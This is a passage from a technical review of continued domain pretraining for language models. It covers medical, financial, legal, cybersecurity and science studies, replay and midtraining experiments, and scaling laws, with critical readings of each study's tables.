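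The 70B pair differed more when the models had to write. When asked to list a patient's current problems, OpenBioLLM had a ROUGE-L of 12.1 and Llama had 25.4. The length or style of the answers could explain part of that gap. Format also affected results on the case questions. Meditron 7B got only 4.9% of the *NEJM* cases right, far below chance, even after Dorfner and colleagues rearranged the prompt to help it.

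### Public articles and restricted notes

PubMed articles, the main source of training text for nearly all the medical models, may have been a poor test of what new text can teach. Jeong and colleagues point out that common collections of pretraining text already include articles from PubMed. Their results therefore don't show that training on private text fails, though they do show that extra training can make a model worse at answering requests, which could happen with any text.

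An older study used text that was probably not in the base model's training data. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues asked whether hospitals still needed specialised models when large general ones, such as GPT-3, could answer from a prompt. They tested twelve models on three tasks that use notes from MIMIC, a collection of Boston hospital records. Researchers can use MIMIC only after completing training and signing an agreement, so little of it should be on the open web.

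One of the comparisons isolates the effect of continued pretraining. The researchers further trained T5-Base, a general model with 220 million parameters, on 13 billion tokens of MIMIC notes (about 2 billion tokens repeated several times). They also trained a model of the same design from scratch on 40 billion tokens of these notes. They then fine-tuned all three models on each task and averaged the scores over three runs.

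| After fine-tuning | T5-Base | Further trained on notes | Trained from scratch on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another (accuracy) | 81.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Answers in radiology reports ($F_1$) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 71.0 |
| Follow-up instructions in discharge notes ($F_1$, averaged over types) | 59.4 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Lehman and colleagues found that continued pretraining added 1.1 to 3.4 points, but a model trained from scratch did better, especially on follow-up instructions. They suspect that they chose a poor learning rate for the continued run. The model trained from scratch was also trained three times as much on notes and had a vocabulary built from clinical text.

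These gains are better evidence about pretraining on private text than the PubMed results are, but they do not show transfer to another hospital. The notes for pretraining and for all three tests came from MIMIC, so the further pretraining may have included some of the test notes, though not their labels. Clinical models outperformed general ones by the most when researchers fine-tuned on only 5% or 10% of the labels, and NYU later found much the same with Lang1.

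The study also tested medical knowledge separately from the ability to read clinical notes. PubMedGPT, a model trained on biomedical articles, scored 10 points higher than GatorTron on US medical licensing questions. GatorTron, which trained mainly on clinical notes and has about an eighth as many parameters, scored 75.9 on the radiology reports, against 69.8 for PubMedGPT. The two models differ in design as well as training text, but Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuned models, where training on articles helped with exam questions but not with notes. This suggests that a company would benefit from training on the kind of document its model will have to read, which private archives can supply.

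With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 80.5% on the first task in the table, while a fine-tuned GatorTron scored 88.3%. At finding follow-up instructions, GPT-3 scored 14.6 and GatorTron 69.0. These results were a strong argument for small clinical models in 2023, but today's general models are far more capable than GPT-3. That matters less for the comparison between T5-Base and its further-trained version, which measures what training on the notes added to a particular model.

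### Medical models of 2025 and 2026

Newer medical models have done better against their base models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 general and medical models on 30 public medical benchmarks. They ranked the models by a weighted average of how often each one beat the others. The table gives this win rate for the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

| Base model | Medical model | Base win rate (%) | Medical win rate (%) |
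|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

The two MedGemma results are the most convincing. In another table in the paper, Ling Flash scores 48.7% and AntAngelMed 48.9%, which would mean almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before it answers and its base model does not, so medical training may explain little of the difference in their scores. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model here but higher on open-ended tasks (56.8% against 51.6%).

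Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for all the models, usually the benchmark's own. They didn't tune it for the medical models, so it has no known bias in their favour, but it may still suit one model in a pair better than the other. Their marking was more lenient than in Jeong and colleagues' main results. Because medical models had often given correct answers in the wrong format, the marking program accepted the answer's letter, its text, or both. This removed a disadvantage that had contributed to the medical models' earlier losses.

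Better training may also have contributed. Warner and colleagues describe these models as medical fine-tunes, so the gains can't be attributed to continued pretraining on raw text alone. Eight of the 30 benchmarks come with training questions, and some of the medical models may have been trained on them. Repeating the separate prompt search and significance tests for Gemma 3 and MedGemma would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the method and how much from the models.

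Other tests of recent models give mixed results. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared the same Gemma and MedGemma models on cases from eight medical specialties. The 4B MedGemma model was more accurate than its general counterpart in most specialties, and its diagnostic accuracy score was 0.24 higher in nephrology and 0.17 higher in emergency medicine. The 27B MedGemma model was better in some specialties but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned model from the Llama 3.1 8B family, scored lower than its general counterpart on two tests of understanding medical jargon. It was also more overconfident about specialist terms.

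The clearest recent evidence on raw text comes from German. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three models on medical pages from a public web crawl. They then merged each adapted model with its original version and reported large gains for 7B models on German medical benchmarks.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* trained eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of the same text. Most did better than the original models on multiple-choice questions and in the judging model's preferences. There was no severe forgetting on general benchmarks, perhaps because the researchers merged these models too.

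Scores on HealthBench, which marks answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, were less favourable. Only two of the eight adapted models scored higher than their originals, and the higher-scoring of the two rose from about 0.16 to 0.18 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers used 180 conversations, most machine-translated into German, so differences this small are uncertain. But a hospital that relied only on the judging model would have chosen seven of the eight adapted models over their originals.

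## Controlled experiments on why further pretraining transfers

The medical comparisons show how adapted models performed, but not which part of their training was responsible. To find the cause, researchers have changed one thing at a time, such as the field of the text, its format or the share of general text mixed in. Most of these experiments use public text and models far smaller than the ones companies now adapt, so they are better evidence of causes than of how large a gain a company should expect.

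### Text from the right field and from the wrong one

Gururangan and colleagues ran the irrelevant-field control in 2020. For each of their eight tasks, they fine-tuned the original RoBERTa, a model adapted to the task's field and a model adapted to an unrelated field. They chose unrelated fields whose vocabulary overlapped little with that of the task's field. For example, they used the computer science model for the news tasks and the biomedical model for the review tasks. The scores are $F_1$, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

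| Task | RoBERTa | Adapted to the right field | Adapted to an unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Role of each sentence in a medical abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Why one paper cites another | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Whether a news article is extremely partisan | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
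| Topic of a news article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Whether a product review is helpful | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Text from the task's own field raised the average by 2.8 points, while text from an unrelated field lowered it by 1.1, so extra training alone can't explain the gains. But more than half of the total gain came from the citation task, which has only 139 test items and on which RoBERTa's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs. Without that task, the average gain was 1.4 points.

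Both computer science tasks improved after training on news. On the task about relations between scientific terms, training on news produced more than half the gain that training on computer science papers did, although variation between runs could account for this. On the task about chemicals and proteins, training on text from the right field scored 4.8 points higher than training on text from the wrong one. About half of that gap came from the right field raising the score, and the rest from the wrong field lowering it. None of the runs mixed in general text (replay), so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage replay would have prevented.

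The field also has to contain something new to the model. News and reviews share much of their vocabulary with RoBERTa's original training text, and gains in those two fields averaged less than a point. After extra training on news, RoBERTa was slightly worse at predicting masked words in held-out news articles (its loss rose from 1.08 to 1.16).

### Different tasks within one field

Gururangan and colleagues also tested much narrower text. For each of eight tasks, they trained a RoBERTa model for 100 passes on that task's unlabelled examples, which improved results on all eight. They then fine-tuned some of these models on the other task from the same field.

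| Task | RoBERTa | Trained on this task's text | Trained on the other task's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| Sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| Citations | 63.0 | 67.4 | 64.1 |
| Scientific terms | 77.3 | 79.3 | 79.1 |

The researchers call the switch harmful because every score in the last column is lower than the one beside it. Relative to RoBERTa itself, training on the other task's text lowered the chemicals and proteins score by 1.5 points but raised both computer science scores. Text chosen for one task can therefore hurt another in the same field or help it a little.

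A small amount of text closely matched to the task can help as much as far more general text from the field. When the researchers kept only 500 labelled examples for the medical abstracts task, RoBERTa scored 79.3. Training on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised the score to 82.5, while training instead on 27 megabytes of other abstracts from the same dataset raised it to 83.4. Finding such text automatically was harder. Training on sentences that software selected as similar to the task scored 1.4 points higher than training on random biomedical sentences for the chemicals and proteins task, but only 0.2 points higher for the abstracts task.

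Yu and colleagues found that adding synthetic text to the pretraining data can help some tasks and harm others. They had adapted ModernBERT to 1.28 billion tokens of academic text, news and reports about climate, and tested whether 140 million tokens of synthetic text would help. Another language model had written this text in the styles of public awareness, industry commentary and environmental journalism. They fine-tuned the models pretrained with and without it using the same ten seeds, and compared the scores seed by seed. The table shows the change in $F_1$ from adding the synthetic text, before and after the final phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls.

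| Task | Before the final phase | After the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting company disclosures into a standard framework | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| Spotting commitments and actions | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| Judging whether a statement is specific | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| Judging its sentiment | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Detecting whether a text is about climate | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text suits tasks with a fixed framework and helps less with the finer points of commitments. The evidence that it suits fixed frameworks is weak, because the gain on the disclosure framework disappeared after the final phase. Performance on commitments got worse at both stages, and the drop was significant on both of their tests each time. The ten seeds vary only the fine-tuning, so part of any difference may come from the particular pretraining runs.

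The harm may also depend on how the sources are combined. A model trained on academic, web and synthetic text together scored 59.5 on commitments, below the original ModernBERT's 65.9. Training a separate model on each source and averaging the three models' parameters produced a model that scored 66.5. This doesn't prove that the sources interfered with each other, because averaging can improve models for other reasons, but it shows that a poor score doesn't necessarily mean the text was useless.

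This means a better score on Larkfield's call summaries is weak evidence that the model will be better at listing promises, even though both tasks concern the same calls. Adding Larkfield's marketing brochures to the transcripts could easily help with one task and hurt the other.

### Knowledge that a model cannot use when prompted

All the experiments so far fine-tuned the model on every task before testing it. A model is usually given an unseen task as a prompt, and further pretraining can then have the opposite effect. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, continued the pretraining of LLaMA 7B, a model without instruction tuning, on raw text from three fields: biomedical paper abstracts, a year of financial news and American court opinions.

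| Average score, before and after training on raw text | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on each task | 64.2 to 66.5 | 79.9 to 80.9 | 42.0 to 45.4 |
| With prompts only | 44.2 to 41.7 | 58.6 to 57.6 | 34.2 to 35.0 |

The adapted models did better in all three fields after fine-tuning, but worse in two of them when only prompted. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on raw text adds knowledge but weakens the ability to answer prompts. They call the second effect drastic, which fits some tests better than others. Accuracy on questions about biomedical abstracts fell by 7 points, but the finance average fell by one and the law average rose. Their direct test of knowledge showed gains of only 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.6 in law, so most of the evidence for new knowledge comes from the fine-tuning results.

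Their remedy was to add about two exercises to each text, like the questions at the end of a schoolbook chapter. They used simple rules to build these from the text. A document's title became the answer to a request for a summary. Two sentences joined by "Therefore" became a question about whether one follows from the other, with "Yes" as the answer. Specialist words became a request for a sentence containing them. For DACIP-RC, Dialpad used GPT-4o-mini to write the exercises, so the trained model may have gained by imitating GPT-4o-mini. The rules used here copy their answers from the text, which rules out that explanation.

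Cheng and colleagues also mixed in general instructions (requests and answers on all kinds of subjects). They tested each component separately and in combination, so these results can be analysed in more detail than their main comparison. The scores are averages, measured with prompts only.

| Training | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 7B) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
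| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The exercises reversed the damage in biomedicine and raised scores in finance and law above their starting points. The full mixture scored highest in all three fields. General instructions alone, with no text from the field, produced a gain of 3.6 points in both finance and law, out of total gains of 4.8 and 4.3 respectively. Most of the improvement in those two fields therefore came from practice at answering, which a company could get from public data.

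If the researchers are right that raw text adds knowledge the model fails to express, then training on general instructions as well should help the model express it. In biomedicine, adding raw text to the instructions raised the score by 1.5 points, although raw text alone had lowered it. The same addition lowered the score by half a point in finance and by 3.1 points in law. The explanation therefore fits the biomedicine result well and the law result badly. The researchers report no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

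Models trained on texts with exercises, but without any general instructions, also did better than the original LLaMA on most types of general task outside the three fields. Cheng and colleagues had selected these tasks to match the types of exercise, so the result shows that practice at a kind of question carries over to other subjects. It is weaker evidence of improvement on kinds of question that the exercises left out.

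### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in finance

In *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce distinguish unseen tasks from unseen datasets for familiar tasks. They adapted the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and tested it on datasets absent from its training. Five of these datasets involved tasks similar to ones the model had trained on. For instance, it had trained on summaries of financial news from one dataset and was tested on summaries from another. The other finance datasets involved new kinds of task, such as judging a borrower's credit or detecting fraud.

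| Familiar kind of task | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 73.1 | 91.1 |
| Sentiment of financial posts and headlines | 77.9 | 95.3 |
| Stance of central bank statements | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| Names in financial documents (ROUGE-1) | 45.0 | 76.7 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 11.5 | 53.8 |

The median gain was 18 points on these five and 1.5 points on 17 new kinds of task. Ke and colleagues write that the adapted model beat the original on 13 of the 17, but their table shows 12.

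Even the 1.5 points are hard to interpret, because scores on seven of the new tasks rose or fell by more than 15 points. Accuracy on one set of insurance claims fell from 97.0% to 35.1%, while on another it rose from 6.4% to 41.5%. Changes this large suggest that the model switched its usual answer on datasets where one answer is far more common, rather than learning or forgetting anything about insurance. On the remaining ten tasks, the changes ranged from −1.8 to +4.3 points.

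Part of the gain on familiar tasks must come from learning the format. GPT-4o scored only 18.2 on the news summaries, about a third of the adapted model's score. A small model is unlikely to understand financial news three times as well as GPT-4o, so summaries of a certain length and style probably score higher on this test.

The gains also come from the whole training recipe, not continued pretraining alone. In preliminary experiments, Ke and colleagues found that continued pretraining taught financial concepts but made the model forget general ones and follow instructions less well. They therefore trained on roughly equal amounts of raw text and instructions at the same time. They then trained the model to prefer correct over incorrect reasoning, using preparation material for a professional exam for financial analysts. On hard questions from that exam, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 55.6%,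 but only to 35.6% without this last stage, so almost none of the gain came from the financial text. The adapted model also did slightly worse than the original on a general test of finance knowledge (64.2% against 65.7%).

### Mixing general text with domain text

Replay restored the Swedish model's ability to sort articles by topic at Bonnier News. Experiments on much smaller models suggest that general text can also improve performance in the specialised field itself. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens. They started with ordinary web text, then switched to a mixture of web text and a specialised source such as code, a practice developers call midtraining. The switch came between about a tenth and two thirds of the way through, depending on the source.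 They then fine-tuned each model and measured its loss on the fine-tuning task and on web text.

The table compares a mixture with a complete switch to the specialised source in models with 160 million parameters. The figures are losses after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds, so lower is better.

| Specialised text after the switch | Loss on the task | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Python task: none | 2.314 | 5.254 |
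| Python task: 20% code | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| Python task: 100% code | 2.219 | 5.369 |
| School mathematics: none | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| School mathematics: 12% mathematics | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| School mathematics: 100% mathematics | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mixtures did better on both measures and had lower task losses at 70 million parameters. But the comparison has a serious flaw. To avoid repeating data, Liu and colleagues started the 20% code mixture after about 13 billion tokens and the pure code after 83 billion, so the mixture's advantage could come from its earlier start. The amount of code doesn't explain the advantage, because by these figures the pure run trained on roughly twice as much code and still did worse.

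A further experiment partly addresses this problem by varying the starting point and the share of code separately. An 80% share of code gave the lowest loss on the Python task when the code was added early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it was added after 105 billion tokens. A company that starts from a finished model is closer to the late case, where keeping plenty of general text worked better. However, these models had at most 160 million parameters, and the learning rate was already falling when the late mixtures began, whereas a company can raise it again.

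Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why domain text can reduce forgetting in later fine-tuning. Let $G$ be the loss on general text and $F$ the loss on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$, moving the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_K$. If both losses are smooth and the steps are small enough, then

$$G(\theta_K) - G(\theta_0) \le L\,\eta\,\big[F(\theta_0) - F_{\min}\big] - \eta \sum_{k} \nabla G(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla F(\theta_k)$$

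The left side is the amount of forgetting. The sum compares the directions in which the task loss and the general loss change at each step, and it adds to the limit when changes that lower the task loss raise the general loss. The first term on the right depends on how far the model starts from the best possible task loss, $F_{\min}$, and on $L$, which measures how abruptly the slope of the general loss can change. A model already trained on the field starts closer to $F_{\min}$, so fine-tuning has less to change.

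This is an upper limit on forgetting, so lowering it does not guarantee that a model forgets less. But it could explain the "less damage" row in Larkfield's table of eight scores, where the adapted model led on lists only because fine-tuning had harmed it less. It also suggests that this protection is a normal effect of continued pretraining. In the experiments, models that improved more on the fine-tuning task also tended to keep more of their ability on web text (correlation of 0.64).

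### Domain text from the start of pretraining

In March 2026, researchers at a company that sells data-curation services tested whether an organisation should mix its own text into pretraining from the beginning, which they call specialised pretraining, or save it for the end. They pretrained models of 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text, with or without a small share of text from one field. Each field supplied 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant repeating the same text about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the field's text alone until its loss on held-out text stopped falling.

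Mixing the text in early reduced the final loss on text from the field by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small. For example, a 2% reduction from a loss of 1.5 would lower perplexity by about 3%. On related tasks, accuracy rose by up to 6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems that the researchers presented with four options, and by up to 4 points on questions about music theory. For each model, the researchers reported the best accuracy among several fine-tuning runs.

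Their explanation is that general text reduces overfitting. During fine-tuning on the field's text alone, the loss on held-out text started to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, repeating the same text dozens of times did much less harm because each batch consisted mostly of other material. The best evidence comes from the music models. Among models with the same loss on the training text, those that had trained on the music early had a lower loss on new music. The model that had already repeated the music 33 times also overfitted less in fine-tuning than the one that had not trained on it.

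Replaying 10% general text during fine-tuning improved the model that had not trained on music early, but that model remained well behind one that had trained on music early and received no replay.

The company sells help with preparing pretraining data, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. One strength of its experiment is that the models with and without early domain text trained on the same total number of tokens. But the researchers compared their models only with others they had trained themselves on similar amounts of text. Developers have trained some open models of this size on trillions of tokens, and a company choosing between the two approaches would want to know how such a model performs after the same fine-tuning.

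Most firms cannot repeat the pretraining of a large model, but one variant in the study is closer to what they can do. The researchers took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and made music 1% of its last 20 billion training tokens. With a smaller collection of 30 million tokens of music, this worked better than mixing the music in from the start, because the model repeated it fewer times. Larkfield could similarly make its transcripts a small share of a long training run on general text, although the experiment does not show how well this works on a finished model that has also been instruction-tuned.

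### Closeness, general ability and format as causes

These experiments point to three causes, and each has different consequences for an unseen task.

The explanation for transfer with the most direct support is closeness between the text and the task. At 1 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that code lowered the loss on the Python task from 2.174 to 1.888, and mathematics lowered the loss on school problems from 0.942 to 0.851. The other 18 combinations of text and task changed the loss by less than 0.02. In their smallest models, a simple comparison of word frequencies predicted the gains with a correlation of 0.87, but much of that correlation probably comes from matching pairs like these two.

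Gains are often narrow partly because text that resembles one task may not resemble the next. This resemblance is also difficult to measure before training. In the specialised pretraining study, five measures of similarity all predicted the gains when the researchers varied the amount of Japanese in a translation model's training text. Across music, proofs and chemistry, the same measures gave conflicting results about which field was closest to general text, and one ranked the fields almost exactly backwards. Only the loss after fine-tuning ranked all three correctly, and a company can measure that only by training a model.

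Retained general ability matters most when the private text is unrelated to the task, as it is when Larkfield's lawyers want lease clauses sorted. Performance on that task probably depends more on how much general text the company mixes in, and how gently it trains the model, than on what its own text contains.

Format has a large effect on prompted tests but a much smaller one on tests after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches both models how to answer. This may explain why two results seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that general instructions supplied most of the gain on prompted tasks in finance and law. Liu and colleagues found that a 5% share of instructions changed the loss after fine-tuning by no more than 0.002 on any of the four tasks. The studies also differ in their models, measures and amounts of instruction data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

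A fair estimate of what domain text adds to a new, prompted task should therefore compare two models that have both been trained to answer prompts. Cheng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Models trained on general instructions plus domain text with exercises scored 4.0 points higher in biomedicine, 1.2 in finance and 0.7 in law than models trained on general instructions alone. Some of that difference must come from the exercises, since adding raw domain text to the same instructions raised scores by 1.5 points in biomedicine and not at all in the other two fields.

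## How gains vary with the amount of data and the size of the model

Before a company pays for continued pretraining, it wants to know how much text it needs and whether a larger model would gain more. Researchers forecast this by training on several amounts of text and fitting a curve to the results. Nearly all of these curves describe how well a model predicts text, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it performs on unseen tasks.

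### How researchers fit a scaling curve

Researchers measure the model's loss on held-out domain text after different amounts of training. The loss often falls roughly as a power law:

$$L_{\text{dom}}(T) = a\,T^{-b}$$

Here $T$ is the number of domain tokens, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Taking logarithms gives $\log L_{\text{dom}} = \log a - b \log T$, so if the law holds, plotting $\log L_{\text{dom}}$ against $\log T$ gives a straight line. Doubling $T$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-b}$, whatever the starting amount.

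Suppose Larkfield's model has a loss of 2.000 on held-out calls after 50 million tokens, and $b$ is 0.02. Each doubling of the data then lowers the loss by about 1.4%. After three doublings, to 400 million tokens, the loss is 1.919 and perplexity has fallen from 7.4 to 6.8. Reducing the loss by the same proportion again would take 3.2 billion tokens in total.

This forecast assumes that the loss can keep falling towards zero. Nobody can fully predict what a customer will say next, so many scaling laws add a floor $E$, giving $L_{\text{dom}}(T) = E + A\,T^{-\beta}$. The table shows Larkfield's loss with and without this floor.

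| Tokens of calls | No floor | Floor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 100 million | 1.972 | 1.968 |
| 200 million | 1.945 | 1.941 |
| 400 million | 1.919 | 1.919 |
| 3.2 billion (forecast) | 1.840 | 1.870 |

The curves differ by less than 0.005 at every amount of data Larkfield has tried, which is too little to show which is right. But the curve with a floor predicts a gain from the next 2.8 billion tokens that is about 40% smaller than the curve without one predicts.

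Researchers also track the loss on general text as a sign of forgetting. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, found that this loss tends to rise at first and then fall, so a single power law cannot describe it. They fit the change from the base model's loss with two power terms:

$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}}(T) = \alpha_2 T^{s_2} + \alpha_3 T^{s_3} + \beta_2$$

One term can capture the early damage and the other the later recovery.

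### Company filings and a flat general loss

Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, fitted such curves to 400 million tokens of US company filings, taken from ten years of annual reports, quarterly reports and proxy statements from 1,000 companies. Ponnock continued pretraining Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, without replay, and measured their loss on 4 million tokens of filings and 4 million tokens of Wikipedia. The learning rate stayed constant, so each checkpoint matches what a shorter run would have produced.

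Loss on the filings fell for both models, most sharply in the first 200 million tokens. The exponents were so small that the curves look nearly flat unless plotted on logarithmic scales. Loss on Wikipedia varied by only about 0.01.

Ponnock attributes the small exponents to the regular language of filings, which a model can learn quickly. Two other possible explanations are that Llama had already trained on many of the filings, which are public, and that the learning rate was low. A low learning rate would also help keep the Wikipedia loss flat.

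Ponnock measured loss and did not test the models on any task, seen or unseen. The study leaves tests of risk classification, data extraction and answering questions about filings to future work. Loss on Wikipedia stayed flat, but the models could still have become worse at some tasks. At eBay, perplexity on general text improved while scores on general tests fell. Thede and colleagues found that changes in general loss in Qwen3.5 models were only weakly related to declines in task ability, especially for reasoning.

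Ponnock also estimates that a model with 32 or 70 billion parameters might need several billion tokens of filings for a similar relative improvement. That estimate is extrapolated from two small models, which are too few to show whether the trend is a straight line.

### Cybersecurity models trained on up to 119 million tokens

In *Less Data, More Security*, Salahuddin, Hussain and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of three models on standards, research papers and books about cybersecurity. They tested the models on questions and compared them with Llama-Primus-Base, an 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model trained on 2.77 billion tokens. They conclude that training on a small, carefully chosen collection can give better results than training on one more than twenty times its size.

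The table gives scores before and after training on three multiple-choice benchmarks. SecEval allows several correct answers per question and gives partial credit.

| Score (%) | Domain tokens | CTI-MCQ | CyberMetric | SecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 million | 62.7 to 64.2 | 85.2 to 85.8 | 75.0 to 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50 million | 68.0 to 68.5 | 89.8 to 90.5 | 74.7 to 78.9 |
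| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 119 million | 70.5 to 71.8 | 92.6 to 93.3 | 50.8 to 86.4 |
| Llama-Primus-Base 8B | 2.77 billion | 66.7 | 86.6 | 50.0 |

The comparison is not matched for model size or prompting. The model that beat Llama-Primus-Base on all three tests has almost nine times as many parameters, and it already scored higher on all three before any cybersecurity training. Of the two 8B models, Llama-Primus-Base did better on CTI-MCQ and CyberMetric. Salahuddin and colleagues tested their own models without worked examples, while the scores for Llama-Primus-Base come from tests with five.

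The 70B model's gain of 36 points on SecEval is also unlikely to come from new knowledge. Before continued pretraining, it scored 24 points lower than the 8B model there, although it was well ahead on the other two benchmarks. It probably had trouble with the multiple-answer format, and the training happened to fix that. Salahuddin and colleagues describe the problem as a weakness in reasoning about several answers at once, but the same training added only 1.3 and 0.7 points on the other benchmarks.

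The CyberMetric gains are 12, 14 and 7 more correct answers, which could be due to chance. The larger models also received more text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of data from that of model size. The gains show no clear trend anyway, since the 8B model gained the most on CTI-MCQ after training on only a million tokens. The team lacked the computing resources to test for forgetting.

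### Half a billion selected tokens against three billion

A scaling curve applies to one way of choosing text. In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining the version of Qwen3-8B without instruction tuning on science text from the SciencePedia collection. Training on 0.5 billion tokens selected by their method gave a higher average score than training on all 3 billion tokens they had drawn from the collection. The tests were OlympicArena (olympiad-style problems) and SciAssess (analysis of scientific papers).

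OPUS selects text during training. At each step it takes a group of candidate passages and estimates how useful each would be:

$$U_z \approx \eta\,\langle u_z, g\rangle - \eta^2\,\langle u_z, G\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $u_z$ is the direction in which passage $z$ would move the parameters, and $g$ is the direction that would improve predictions of a small set of reference text. The term with $g$ raises the scores of passages that would move the parameters in that direction. $G$ is the sum of the directions of the passages already chosen, so the term with $G$ lowers the scores of passages that would repeat their effect. OPUS then randomly selects half of the candidates, favouring those with high scores, and trains on them.

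The method selected half a billion tokens for training after screening about a billion, so a company would save more on training than on collecting text. The advantage over training on the full collection was less consistent in individual subjects than in the averages, and Wang and colleagues tested these models only on science.

Such a method could be less useful for unseen tasks because of its reference text. In separate experiments that trained small models from scratch, the researchers chose reference text resembling the test questions, which a company facing a new task would not have. Those experiments also show that an average gain can depend heavily on one test. One model beat random selection by an average of 1.5 points across ten tests, but about four fifths of that lead came from a single two-option test, on which the model scored 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

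*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine, where training on 1 billion selected tokens improved adaptation more than training on 10 billion tokens with ordinary replay. A low training loss can be a misleading sign of adaptation. The run with 50% replay had the lowest loss, about 1.47, because familiar general text is easy to predict, but the run with selected text adapted better despite ending at about 1.80.

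These two results mean that Larkfield can't expect the gain another company reported just because it trains on the same number of tokens, though the amount of text may still matter.

### Laws for the best share of domain text

With a fixed training budget, more domain text leaves less room for replay. Gu and colleagues tried to predict the best balance, which they call the critical mixture ratio, the largest share of domain text that keeps damage to general ability within a set limit. They required the general loss to stop rising before the end of training and to finish at most 0.05 above its starting value, equivalent to a 5% rise in perplexity.

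Researchers pretrained four models from scratch on 200 billion tokens of general text, then continued pretraining them on 20 billion tokens with varying shares of financial text. For each model, they fitted the final loss as a power law in the share of financial text $R$, $L(R) = \alpha R^s + \beta$, and combined this fit with the loss curves over training tokens.

| Parameters | Critical share of financial text |
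|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% |
| 940 million | 34.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% |

In a run of 20 billion tokens, the largest model could therefore train on about 9.6 billion tokens of financial text and the smallest on about 6 billion. The critical share also rises with longer training, because the general loss has more time to recover. The smallest model's critical share was 36.7% for academic papers, which were more common in the original training data than financial text.

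Gu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for new knowledge, but differences in how thoroughly the models had been pretrained could explain part of the trend. All four models were each pretrained on 200 billion tokens, which is about 435 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 65 for the largest. The scaling law also needs a separate fit for each model size, so a company cannot use it to choose the data mix for a large model from runs on a small one.

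Another formula from 2024, the D-CPT law, does include model size. *Position* (2025) gives it as

$$L(N, D, r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

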